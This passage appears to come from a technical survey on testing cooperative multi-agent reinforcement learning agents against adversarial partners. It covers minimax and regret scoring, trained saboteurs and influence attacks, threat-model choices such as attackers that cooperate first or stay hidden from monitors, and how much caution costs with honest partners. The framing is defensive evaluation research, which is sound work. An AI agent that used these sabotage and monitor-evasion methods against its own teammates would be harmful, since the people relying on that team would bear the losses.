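These scores can also guide training. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, start from the difficulty of choosing a prior distribution over environments without any knowledge of them. Their solution is to imagine a game in which an opponent, called nature, chooses the worst prior for the agent without seeing its policy. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply this idea to partners. If β(σ) is the probability of meeting partner σ, the agent's problem is

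maximise over π the minimum over β of Σ β(σ) × J(π, σ)

For any fixed policy, the worst prior puts all its weight on the partner with the lowest return, since no weighted average can be lower than that. The policy that solves the problem therefore has the highest possible minimum return over the training partners. Its mean return over any mix of those partners is at least that minimum.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that nature's choice can produce "absurd solutions", such as an environment in which all rewards are zero. With partners, nature could always choose one that ruins every episode, and the agent would learn nothing. Replacing return with regret avoids this, because the agent then minimises its highest expected regret and nature gains nothing by choosing such a partner.

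The three-agent example illustrates the regret version. An agent that randomly adopts the adaptive agent's behaviour with probability 2/3 or the solitary agent's with probability 1/3 before each encounter has an expected regret of 2.67 with skilled partners or adversaries and 1 with low-skill partners. Its maximum expected regret is lower than that of any of the three original agents. The worst prior for this agent is 5/9 adversaries and 4/9 skilled partners, because no other combination of the three behaviours would bring its expected regret below 2.67 under that mix. These shares are the mix in which uncertainty about the partner harms the agent most, rather than an estimate of how common adversaries are.

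Villin and colleagues also use return, which avoids having to train a best response to every partner. To exclude completely hopeless partners, they require at least two policies to earn different returns with each partner. This condition is weak, because the partner that wrecks the task would pass if one agent earned −24.9 with it and the others earned −25. The minimum would then rank the agents by a difference of 0.1.

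The training method starts with equal weights on all partners. At each step it measures the agent's return with every partner and moves weight towards partners with low returns or, in the regret version, high regret. It then improves the policy under the new weights.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and several that react to the agent's moves. The agent also played with a copy of itself. The new partners were 512 randomly altered versions of the training partners.

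| Trained for | Mean (training / new partners) | Minimum (training / new) | Maximum regret (training / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 7.69 / 8.34 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 9.00 / 9.00 |
| Maximum regret | 8.23 / 7.96 | 2.26 / 2.78 | 3.79 / 4.35 |
| Mean, equal weights | 8.54 / 8.07 | 2.00 / 2.48 | 4.97 / 5.63 |

Each policy came first on the score it was trained for when tested with the training partners. With the new partners, the maximin policy also had the highest mean. This may be because defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating within a round, and the altered partners sometimes cooperated by accident.

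The maximin policy never learned how to respond to cooperation, because its worst-case prior favoured the partner that always defects and it hardly ever met cooperation in training. In this test, no other policy could match its minimum score with a lower maximum regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To earn 3 points with a partner that always defects, an agent must defect in every round for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent will therefore defect throughout and earn 3 each, whereas two cooperating copies would earn 12, so the agent's regret is 9. An agent that had learned to respond to cooperation could still achieve a higher mean score.

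None of these partners is adversarial. The partner that always defects is a fixed program whose choices happen to be bad for a cooperator, and the maximin policy did just as badly when paired with a copy of itself.

### Does the guarantee extend to new partners?

Villin and colleagues also prove a bound for partners that resemble those in training. The distance ε between two partners is the largest total difference in their action probabilities in any situation. With two possible actions, ε = 0.5 allows each probability to shift by up to 25 percentage points. If an episode lasts T steps and the largest reward in one step is r, the bound is

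difference in return < ε × T² × r / 2

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the bound allows a difference of 11.25. Returns in this game range from 0 to 15. The maximin policy's minimum return in training was 3, so the theorem guarantees only that its return with nearby partners stays above −8.25, which is true of any policy. The regret bound is twice as large, at 22.5, although regret cannot exceed 15.

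The proof also omits a term for one round. With that term restored, the same argument gives a bound of 15, the full range of returns. A more direct calculation gives a tighter bound. If two such partners use the same random draws, they choose the same action at least 75% of the time, and the agent's return cannot change until their actions first differ. Adding up the possible losses gives a difference of at most about 6.3, which is still too large to guarantee a minimum of 3.

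In the experiment, the changes were much smaller than the bound allows. The maximin policy's minimum stayed at exactly 3, but only because its worst case was playing with a copy of itself, which involves no new partner. The minimax-regret policy's maximum regret rose from 3.79 to 4.35.

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, so it is far weaker for longer tasks. In a 400-step game of Overcooked with 20 points per soup, a guarantee to within one soup would require partners that differ in no more than about one action in 160,000. A saboteur differs from an honest cook far more than that, so a worst-case guarantee over honest training partners gives no useful protection against a saboteur.

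### Results in collaborative cooking

The second experiment used two kitchens from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different preferences, such as how much weight each gave its partner's rewards, and used another ten for the test. They trained each agent three times. The table gives average scores.

| Trained for | Mean (training / new partners) | Minimum (training / new) | Maximum regret (training / new) |
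|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 266.9 / 195.7 | 225.3 / 66.0 | 266.0 / 266.4 |
| Maximum regret | 232.0 / 172.2 | 144.3 / 65.1 | 230.7 / 248.2 |
| Mean, equal weights | 209.7 / 151.4 | 96.8 / 33.6 | 357.6 / 327.1 |

The maximin agent had the best mean as well as the best minimum, even with the training partners. This is surprising because the agent trained with equal weights was optimising that mean. The equal-weights agent had evidently not finished learning, since in one kitchen it still earned almost nothing with at least one partner. Villin and colleagues think that shifting the weights towards difficult partners sped up learning by acting as a curriculum. The results are good evidence for the training method, but they offer little guidance on which score a tester should use.

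With new partners, the maximin agent's minimum fell from 225 to 66, about the same as the minimax-regret agent's. The two agents' maximum regret also differed only within the margin of error. On a further set of partners supplied with Melting Pot, the maximin agent had lower maximum regret (118 against 187). The researchers suggest that their estimates of the best responses may have been too rough for the regret version to work well. They chose the partners' preferences to produce cooperative behaviour, so these results do not show how either agent would do with a saboteur.

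### Using a limit on the adversary share

A tester who doesn't know p exactly may still be able to put a limit on it. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study this case in games where one team does not know what type of situation it faces, such as where the other team has hidden its flag. They classify decision rules by whether the rule uses payoff or regret and by how much it relies on the assumed probabilities. The mean relies on them completely, while the minimum payoff and the maximum regret do not use them. Their own rule assumes only that rare types will stay rare, and minimises the highest expected regret over all distributions that respect this limit.

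Applied to partners, the rule could cap adversaries at 15% of encounters and leave the mix of honest partners open. The highest expected regret is then 0.15 × 22 = 3.3 for the trusting agent, 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.45 for the adaptive agent, and 6 for the solitary agent, whose worst case is a population of only skilled partners. The adaptive agent has the lowest maximum if the cap is above about 5%, and the trusting agent has the lowest if it is below that.

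A tester can use the same limit with returns instead of regret. Aggarwal and How compared the two in a small game with three types, one of which had a probability of 5% that could rise to 15%. The rule based on returns guaranteed a return of at least 0.627, while the rule based on regret guaranteed at least 0.435. Averaged over all the distributions that the limit allowed, however, the regret rule earned 0.735 and the returns rule 0.696.

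### Which score suits which decision?

The mean suits an operator who has many encounters, can offset losses in one with gains in another, and has a reliable estimate of p. A delivery company that loses a few parcels to a hostile partner may be in this position. If each loss falls on a different person, gains elsewhere do not compensate that person, and CVaR is more appropriate. The operator should choose α based on the size of the bad tail it needs to control, and check whether nearby values of α give the same ranking.

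Villin and colleagues recommend the minimum score when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, and give the example of avoiding deaths in surgery. But an operator with a definite threshold may do better to reject agents that fall below it and compare the rest by their mean scores. With a threshold of −5, for example, the adaptive and solitary agents would both pass, and the adaptive agent would have the higher mean at any p below 45%.

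Maximum regret is a reasonable choice when the operator cannot estimate p and both excessive trust and excessive caution would greatly reduce the return. It suits a designer who has to release one agent for many workplaces, some safe and some not. But regret can be low even when the loss is large, so an operator that could not survive a large loss should also check the return.

### Where could the adversary share come from?

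A rough estimate of p is enough if it puts p on the correct side of each crossover point. In the example, the adaptive agent has the best mean for any p between 4% and 45%, so an estimate of 10% could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing the choice.

Records of past incidents can help estimate p, but they leave out adversaries that nobody detected. Security audits of a random sample of partners can also help if the auditors can recognise a compromised one. To be 95% confident that p is below 4%, they would have to examine 74 partners and find no adversary. The relevant share is of encounters rather than partners, since one hostile partner may take part in many tasks.

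Without records, the tester can estimate how many partners an attacker could realistically take over. For example, if only one supplier's robots accept remote updates and they handle 10% of the tasks, an attack through those updates could affect at most 10% of encounters. This limit suits Aggarwal and How's rule if the attacker has no other route.

A past estimate of the adversary share p may also stop being valid once the agent is in use. Aggarwal and How note that an informed opponent can shift the probabilities a policy relies on. At p = 2%, the trusting agent has the better mean, 7.44 against 7.07 for the adaptive agent. But an attacker gains far more from sabotaging the trusting agent. If this attracted enough attackers to raise the trusting agent's adversary share to 5%, its mean would fall to 6.6, and the adaptive agent would be the better choice. The tester should therefore compute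 each agent's mean using the adversary share that agent is likely to attract.

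## How are adversarial partners built for a test?

The scores in the previous section are calculated from an agent's return with an adversarial partner, and that return depends on how well the tester builds the partner. The trusting agent in the example earned −20 with a saboteur. With a less capable saboteur, it might have earned 5, and the tester would have seen little cause for concern.

Test partners range from programs that act at random to attackers trained to exploit a particular agent. The stronger ones take more work to build and usually find more faults, but the simpler ones are still useful as a check on them.

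### Random and idle partners

A partner that acts at random or does nothing takes almost no effort to build. Testing with one shows whether an agent fails as soon as its teammate stops helping, but the test can badly underestimate what an adversary could do.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, compared trained and untrained opponents in competitive games between two simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games. A blocker trained to beat that particular runner won 86%.

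### Scripted situations

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a programmer checks that code gives the right output for a chosen input. They put Overcooked agents in situations where the right response is obvious to a person, and checked whether the agent produced it within a time limit. The situations fell into three groups:

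- *Unusual states*: for example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter and the agent should deliver it.
- *Partner behaviour that is visible at once*: for example, the partner blocks the onion dispenser and the agent should take an onion from a counter instead.
- *Partner behaviour that takes time to recognise*: the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent should take over its tasks.

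Each situation had several versions with different starting positions. Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times and scored the agent by its share of successes. They also measured its average reward with 20 held-out partners. Half were models that imitated human play, and the rest were planning programs with human-like limitations.

Unit test scores and average reward often did not improve together. When training episodes started from positions in recorded human games, agents did better on the unit tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of imitation models and planning programs, rather than imitation models alone, raised average reward considerably but left unit test scores about the same. A researcher who looked only at average reward would have rejected the first change and overrated the second.

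No trained agent scored above 65%. To check that these low scores were not due to impossible tests, Knott and colleagues also ran a planning program at its most capable setting. It scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on visible partner behaviour and 75% on partner behaviour that takes time to recognise.

These scripts represent absent, stubborn or confused partners, but a blocked dispenser causes the same problem whatever the partner's motive. A tester could write hostile scripts in the same way. One partner might pick up the last plate and never put it down, and another might cook normally for 200 steps and then stand in a doorway. Scripts are easy to repeat and understand, but they cover only the attacks the tester has thought of.

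### Attackers trained against other agents

A tester can find less obvious attacks by training the attacker. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained attackers once and then reused them to test other teams. In their simulated factory, four or eight agents must each visit machines for four tasks and then leave by an exit. They travel on narrow conveyor belts, where they can block each other.

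The researchers trained a hostile counterpart for every honest agent. In each episode, they randomly chose which positions in the team the hostile agents would take. For the test, they stopped training both sides and paired teams with hostile agents from other training runs. They scored each team by the share of its honest members that finished, because the total return falls whenever a hostile agent replaces an honest one, however well the others cope.

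The most effective hostile agents stopped 67% of honest agents from finishing in the four-agent factory and 71% in the eight-agent one. Random agents stopped fewer, but they made up only half of the agents, whereas the hostile agents made up at least three-quarters, so some of the difference may be due to there being more of them. The 71% also includes a group of honest agents that failed to finish the eight-agent task even when they trained without attackers.

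Reused attackers give every tested agent the same challenge, and the tester has to train them only once. A tester could also choose a varied set of them, much as ZSC-Eval does with honest partners, to avoid counting one attack many times. But reused attackers may miss a fault that only one agent has. In the factory, the hostile agents tried to get close to others and block them, so they had more trouble stopping cautious teams whose members avoided everyone, though such teams might still have other faults.

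### Attackers trained against the tested agent

The most demanding option is to train an attacker with the tested agent itself. As noted earlier, an attacker can treat a frozen agent as part of its environment, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. Suppose that in state s the attacker takes action a and the tested agent takes action b with probability π(b | s). The environment then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). From the attacker's side, the chance of reaching s′ is

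T_attack(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, and the attacker can be trained on it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the tested agent has a memory, that memory is part of the environment's state, but the attacker can't see it. If the agent kept learning, the environment would change while the attacker trained, and the attacker would no longer face an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

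The attacker needs to play with the agent but doesn't need access to its internal workings. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of its victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The trained blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions instead of blocking, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. They then retrained the original runner against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner. A tester therefore needs to train a new adversary for each new version of an agent.

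Even an attacker of this kind may not be the worst partner possible. The return with any allowed attacker σ is therefore only an upper limit on the guaranteed return:

G(π) ≤ J(π, σ)

A low return is good evidence of a weakness, while a high return may mean only that the attacker learned badly.

### Adversarial minority influence

Early attacks on cooperative teams relied on access that a real attacker might not have. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), attacked one member of a StarCraft II team by altering what it observed. They first learned which of that member's actions would hurt the team most, then used the member's neural network to calculate changes in its observations that would produce those actions.

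Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, instead trained an attacker that occupies one seat and can influence its teammates only through its own actions. It sees the full state of the game during training but only its own observations during the attack. The method, AMI, gives the attacker a second reward for steering its teammates:

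attacker's reward = harm to the team + λ × influence on teammates

The weight λ sets how much the influence counts. One common measure of influence is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about a teammate's next action minus the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. An attacker can raise it without influencing anyone, by matching its actions to what its teammates were about to do. AMI removes the part of the measure that rewards this matching.

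AMI also trains the attacker to push teammates toward particular actions. A second learner picks a target action for each teammate at every step and learns by trial and error which targets do the most long-term harm. A neural network predicts the teammates' next actions, and the attacker's bonus grows as the predictions approach the targets.

The researchers compared AMI with four other attacks on six StarCraft II tasks and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. AMI did the most harm in ten of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten units against 11, its victims split into groups that reached the enemy at different times and scattered their fire. The researchers also tried the attacks on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. With the other attacks, the honest robots gathered as usual while the attacker moved away. With AMI, the attacker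 lured one of the honest robots away from the group.

All the victim teams learned by the same method, so the experiment compares attackers rather than the agents being tested. One of the weaker attacks was Gleave and colleagues' method, adapted for teams. In most of the tasks, a tester who used only that attack would have overestimated the team's guaranteed return.

### Do results carry over from one attack to another?

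In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams that withstand one kind of disturbance also withstand others. They used 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. They changed 15 training settings one at a time across three learning methods to produce 34 versions of each team, and trained every version with five random seeds.

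They tested each team under 27 conditions, for a total of 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments. One condition had no disturbance. Thirteen measured *robustness*, the return while a disturbance continued. The other 13 measured *resilience*, the return when a new episode started from the state the disturbance left.

Six of the 13 disturbances corrupted what the agents observed, six changed their actions, and one varied the environment. The changes to actions most resemble an adversarial partner. They included random actions, the worst-looking action at each step, and a learned attack, applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.

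Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to withstand mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, and between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. Li, Mao and colleagues call these categories "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that correlations were lower between categories than within them.

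The choice of attack also affected which learning method looked best. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while the other two methods coped better with disturbed observations. However, some defences may carry over to other attacks. The team trained with EIR-MAPPO, the belief-based method described earlier, also withstood corrupted observations that it had not encountered in training.

These robustness scores provide little evidence about how agents handle saboteurs, for two reasons. They are average returns under disturbance, so a severe failure can go unnoticed. It is also unclear how much control the single attacker had. The main text gives the hostile policy a weight of 20%, which is more like a partner with an intermittent fault than a saboteur, but an appendix gives the learned attacker full control.

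Choosing better training settings for each task raised robustness by 35% on average and the return without disturbances by 53%. But the researchers appear to have chosen the settings using the same disturbances on which they report the gains. To find out whether the gains extend beyond those disturbances, a tester would need attackers that were not used to choose the settings.

### What the threat model must fix

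Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another, so a tester has to state which attackers a result covers. The most basic choice is the number of adversaries. A test with a single saboteur can be misleading, as the anti-virus example showed. The tester should also decide whether several adversaries can recognise each other and act together, as the hostile agents in the factory could.

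The adversarial partner's seat matters because some team members can do more harm than others. The AMI experiments always put the attacker in the first seat, while Phan and colleagues drew seats at random. Suppose the team loses 10 points when the attacker is in any of three seats and 90 when it is in the fourth. The average loss over random seats is 30, but an attacker that can choose its seat will cause a loss of 90. Random seats are therefore suitable for testing accidental faults, but tests of deliberate attacks need a separate result for each seat.

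The tester must also decide what the attacker observes and what information it has about the tested agent. An attacker may observe the full state or only its own sensor readings, and it may or may not have practised with the agent beforehand. More information does not always produce a stronger attack. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks that used only the agents' observations matched or beat an attack with more information in six of ten tasks.

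A trained attacker could learn to cooperate first and attack later, but it may never discover this strategy because the reward comes only after a long period of good behaviour. A tester can instead set the timing directly, by having an honest policy control the partner until a chosen step and a trained attacker control it afterwards. Repeating the test with different handover times would show whether the agent becomes more vulnerable as it comes to trust its partner.

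The last choice is whether the attacker must look honest. *Model and Method* (2022) describes attacks during training that are limited so that the other agents cannot distinguish them from normal behaviour. A tester could limit how far the attacker's action probabilities depart from an honest partner's, or remove the attacker once a monitor flags it. ROTATE's competence bound would be too strict here because it is meant to rule out sabotage. An attacker that doesn't need to hide can do more harm at each step but is easier to recognise. A test with only open attackers therefore favours agents that detect obvious sabotage, even if they miss subtle sabotage.

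### When the attacker defeats every agent

An attacker can be too strong for a test to reveal anything about the agents. Knott and colleagues decided against an unrestricted adversary in Overcooked because it could stand at the delivery point and prevent any agent from scoring. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft II experiments, the attack on one team member cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to zero. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports attacks that reduced the win rates of two learning methods from 100% to below 15%, and in some experiments to zero for both, which makes it impossible to rank the two methods by win rate in those experiments.

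A tester can check whether such an encounter was winnable by training a best response to the frozen attacker. If the best response also earns almost nothing, as in the sabotage game, the encounter is uninformative. Gleave and colleagues' runner, by contrast, won almost every game once it could no longer see the blocker, so it could have won games that it lost.

But the best response has an unfair advantage because it has trained with that exact attacker. A fairer comparison is with an agent that is told only that its partner is adversarial. The tester must also train a new attacker against this informed agent, which may otherwise do well only because the attacker learned to exploit a different agent. If the informed agent still does much better than the tested agent, the tested agent probably loses points because it fails to recognise the threat. Li and colleagues ran this kind of check when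 they compared EIR-MAPPO with a version that received the true types.

If even the informed agent earns almost nothing against new attackers, the tester can change the task or the threat model. A second delivery point, for example, would stop one cook from blocking every order. The tester could also let the attacker control the partner for only some of the steps and repeat the test at several levels of control. Two agents that both score zero against full control might score 80 and 45 when the attacker controls one step in five. The tester would then have to report that the comparison covers only the weaker attack.

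### When the attacker is too weak

A weak attacker is harder to notice because its failures make the victim look robust. In Gleave and colleagues' sumo game, the trained attacker won 62% of games against one victim and 45% against another. Ordinary opponents, which had not trained to exploit these victims, did better against both, so the attacker had clearly not found the most harmful strategy against either.

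A tester should therefore run the random, scripted and reused partners alongside the trained attacker. If the threat model allows one of these partners and it does more harm than the trained attacker, the trained attacker is too weak. The lowest return measured with any allowed partner gives the tightest upper bound on the worst-case return. Training has also fallen short if an attacker does less harm than one that knows less, because it could have ignored the extra information.

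Swapping attackers between tested agents is another inexpensive check. The table shows an invented example with two agents.

| | Random partner | Scripted saboteur | Attacker trained against A | Attacker trained against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Agent B | 65 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

A scores 40 points with its own attacker but only 25 with the attacker trained against B, so A's own attacker missed a more harmful strategy. B scores 30 with its own attacker, so A would look safer if the tester ran each agent only with its own attacker. The guaranteed return is at most 25 for A and at most 30 for B. These limits don't prove that B is safer, because a better attacker might lower either one.

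Training several attackers from different random seeds reduces the risk that one unlucky run decides the result. Each tested agent should face the same number of attackers with the same amount of training, and the tester should extend the training until the returns stop falling. Even then, every attacker may have missed the same fault. The tester can estimate this risk by planting a fault in a copy of the agent, for example by making it freeze whenever its partner holds two plates in succession. If the attackers miss the planted fault, their failure to find others is not good evidence that the agent has no others.

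## Does caution towards adversaries cost cooperation with honest partners?

Training an agent against a strong attacker can make it more careful, but a careful agent may also turn down help from honest partners. How much this hurts performance depends largely on whether the agent can complete the task without the partner.

### The stag hunt

The *stag hunt* is a standard model of a task that needs both players. Two hunters separately choose stag or hare. In the version used here, each earns 5 if both choose stag, a hunter who chooses stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who chooses hare always earns 3. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, choosing stag earns 5q on average, so it is better than hare when 5q > 3, or q > 0.60.

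Now suppose the agent dislikes risk and subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the average return of each option. Hare carries no risk. Stag pays 5 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 5√(q(1 − q)), and the agent is indifferent between the two when

5q − 0.2 × 5√(q(1 − q)) = 3

The solution is q ≈ 0.69. With a partner that joins 65% of the time, the cautious agent hunts hare and gets 3 points, although hunting stag would average 3.25.

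Adding adversaries does not necessarily justify this caution. Suppose honest partners hunt stag 70% of the time and 5% of partners are adversaries that never do, so q is 0.665. An agent without the penalty hunts stag and averages 3.33 points, while the cautious agent earns 3. The cautious agent gains 3 points against each adversary and loses 0.5 on average with each honest partner, but honest partners are 19 times as common.

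These figures count only the agent's own points. If the two hunters share their total, as in a fully cooperative task, stag is worth hunting once q passes 0.30, because an agent that hunts hare may leave its partner with nothing. The same risk penalty raises that threshold to 0.34.

### Moving the caution into learning

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, prove that risk aversion over returns always raises the threshold in a stag hunt. They approximate the risk-adjusted return as the mean minus β standard deviations. If q* is the ordinary threshold, solving the indifference condition near q* gives

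new threshold ≈ q* + β√(q*(1 − q*))

In the example this is 0.70, close to the exact 0.69. The formula printed in the paper also divides the last term by the payoff spread, which is 5 here, and would give 0.62. The threshold rises with either formula, but the division looks like a mistake because it would make the agent's choice depend on the payoffs' units.

Their remedy is to leave the returns alone and make the learning process more cautious. A learning agent compares each reward with a baseline, such as its recent average, and makes an action more likely if the reward was higher. Ganguly and colleagues' method, RATTL, multiplies the adjustments for stag by a trust factor:

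trust factor = 1 / (1 + β × q̂(1 − q̂))

Here q̂ is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts stag. With β = 1 and a partner that hunts stag half the time, the factor is 0.8, so a failed stag hunt discourages the agent a fifth less. The adjustments for hare stay the same.

The paper sketches a proof that this lowers the threshold, but the proof's starting condition implies that the effect depends on the baseline. In the example with β = 1, a baseline of 4.5 left over from a good period lowers the threshold to about 0.53. A baseline of 3 leaves it at 0.60, and a baseline of 2 raises it to 0.65. The method may therefore help an agent through a bad period without making it more cooperative in general.

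In the main experiments, the partner's strategy was redrawn at random at every step. With heavy noise, RATTL hunted stag more than 92% of the time and a standard learner about 75%. But such a partner should hunt stag about half the time, and in the example game stag would then earn 2.5 and hare 3, so a high rate of stag shows persistence but not always success. A further experiment fits the theorem better. Under 40% partner noise, cooperation fell to about 50% for risk-averse agents but stayed above 90% for risk-neutral ones. The paper calls β = 1 risk-seeking in one experiment and risk-averse in the other, so the two are hard to compare.

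Ganguly and colleagues also define a *price of paranoia*, which is the two players' total payoff when the agent responds well to its partner, divided by their total when the agent plays its safest strategy with the same partner. If the partner always hunts stag, the totals are 10 and 3, and the ratio is 3.33. Elsewhere they assume that both players switch to hare, which makes the second total 6 and the ratio 1.67, so a tester who reports this number should state what the partner does. The ratio also doesn't measure the losses that caution prevents when the partner is hostile.

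None of the partners in these experiments was a saboteur, and RATTL could be a poor defence against one. Its trust factor is lowest for the least predictable partner, so a saboteur that joins half the hunts at random weakens the agent's reaction the most. The factor also works only while the agent is learning, so it affects a frozen policy only through earlier training.

### When caution increases cooperation

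Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. By *strategic risk aversion* they mean caution about what other players will do. An agent with policy π and partner σ scores itself with the most harmful imagined partner σ′, but the imagined partner pays a penalty for departing from the real one:

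risk-adjusted value = minimum over σ′ of { J(π, σ′) + KL(σ′, σ) / τ }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for departures is very large and the agent is nearly risk-neutral. As τ grows, the value approaches the agent's guaranteed return.

Qu and colleagues prove two theorems about games in which players share a reward but each bears the cost of their own effort. The first covers a class of games in which the reward depends on the sum of the players' contributions. In these games, the expected shared reward rises steadily with τ, up to a limit beyond which the solution breaks down.

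In the paper's example, two robots push an object, and the ideal total force is 1. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of 0.33, because its own effort counts fully against it and it expects the other to push too. With τ = 1 (and the paper's setting for randomness in the robots' choices), each pushes with 0.40, which is the best equal share once effort is taken into account. As τ approaches 2, the forces approach 0.50 each. The total force is then close to the ideal, but each robot is worse off than without risk aversion, because the extra effort outweighs the benefit of the stronger push.

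The second theorem concerns free-riding, which the paper measures as the difference between two players' expected effort costs. For any chosen difference, if the players are risk-averse enough, no equilibrium has a larger difference. A free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so a cautious player does some of the work itself.

Qu and colleagues' method, SRPO, trains each agent against an imagined adversary that lowers the agent's return while staying close to its real partner's current policy. They compare it with the same learning algorithm without the adversary. In a small kitchen based on Overcooked, the cooks shared the reward for delivering onions, but each lost reward for its own movements. In all 30 training runs without the adversary, one cook avoided moving and left the work to the other. When two cooks that avoided moving were paired from different runs, they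 got little done. With SRPO, both cooks worked, and they did as well with partners from other runs as with the partners they had trained with.

SRPO performed slightly worse in training on a game of tag but much better against an unfamiliar runner. In a simulated warehouse, robots trained with it in teams of four also delivered more than ordinary ones when the team grew to ten. Qu and colleagues then trained pairs of small language models to debate school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models got right rose by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, though each setting had only one training run.

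The partners in these tests were unfamiliar, and some were free-riders, but none had learned to do harm. The penalty in the definition also heavily penalizes the imagined adversary for actions the real partner rarely takes, and rules out actions the real partner never takes. The agent would therefore get little training against a saboteur whose methods are rare among honest partners.

### Why the two results differ

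Another example from Qu and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Each of two players can contribute, which lowers that player's payoff by 0.4, and both receive 1 if at least one contributes. The table compares this game with the stag hunt.

| | Agent contributes | Agent does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 if the partner joins, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| One contributor is enough | 0.6 | 1 if the partner contributes, otherwise 0 |

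Apart from the scale, the two games offer the same choice between a safe option and a gamble on the partner. The gamble is to contribute in the stag hunt and to leave the work to the partner in the second game. The penalty of 0.2 standard deviations again moves the threshold from 0.60 to 0.69. But in the second game the agent contributes when q is below the threshold, so caution makes it contribute more often.

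The type of risk measure matters less. Qu and colleagues' definition also discourages cooperation in the stag hunt. For an agent choosing between always hunting stag and always hunting hare, the threshold for hunting stag rises from 0.60 to about 0.66 at τ = 0.1 and 0.85 at τ = 0.5. The theorem on free-riding even covers the stag hunt, which can be written as a shared reward of 8 if both hunt stag and 3 otherwise, with 3 subtracted for each player who hunts stag. If both players hunt hare, nothing is subtracted from either player's reward, so there is no free-riding, but the players also fail to cooperate.

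The earlier results fit this explanation. Training against a return-minimising partner worked well in the kitchen where each cook could make soup alone, and badly in the foraging task, where every item needed two agents. A tester who wants to know how much caution reduces cooperation with honest partners should therefore include both kinds of task.

### The cost of a false alarm

An agent that is cautious only with partners it suspects can avoid some of this loss, but it will sometimes suspect an honest one. In the stag hunt, the agent loses 2 points if it switches to hare when its partner was going to hunt stag, and 3 points if it fails to switch against an adversary. It should therefore switch only if the probability of an adversary is above 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. If the honest partner's loss counts as well, a mistaken switch lowers the pair's total from 10 points to 3, so the threshold rises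 to 7 / (7 + 3), or 70%.

The earlier detector correctly identifies 82% of adversaries and 82% of honest partners. If 5% of partners are adversaries, acting on its warnings saves the agent an average of 0.05 × 0.82 × 3 = 0.12 points per encounter but loses it 0.95 × 0.18 × 2 = 0.34 points through false alarms, so the agent would do better to ignore the detector. If the agent lost 20 points to a missed adversary instead of 3, the saving would rise to 0.82 points, and the agent would benefit from using the detector. Using it would still do more harm than good if the honest partner's losses also counted, because the combined loss from false alarms would be 1.20 points.

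False alarms can also last, because an honest partner left to hunt alone may switch to hare too, and the agent may take this as proof that its suspicion was right. The agent can remedy this by trying stag again after a while. If ten rounds remain and an honest partner would rejoin at once, a successful attempt gains 20 points and a failed one loses 3. Trying again is then worthwhile if the partner has more than a 3/23 (about 13%) chance of being honest, so an agent that withdraws permanently at the first alarm may be far too cautious.

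### Restricted Nash responses

Poker researchers have studied a similar choice. A program with a model of its opponent can exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but it may lose heavily if the model is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The program prepares for an opponent that must follow the model with probability w and is otherwise free to do as much damage as possible. At w = 0 the program plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at w = 1 it plays the best response to the model.

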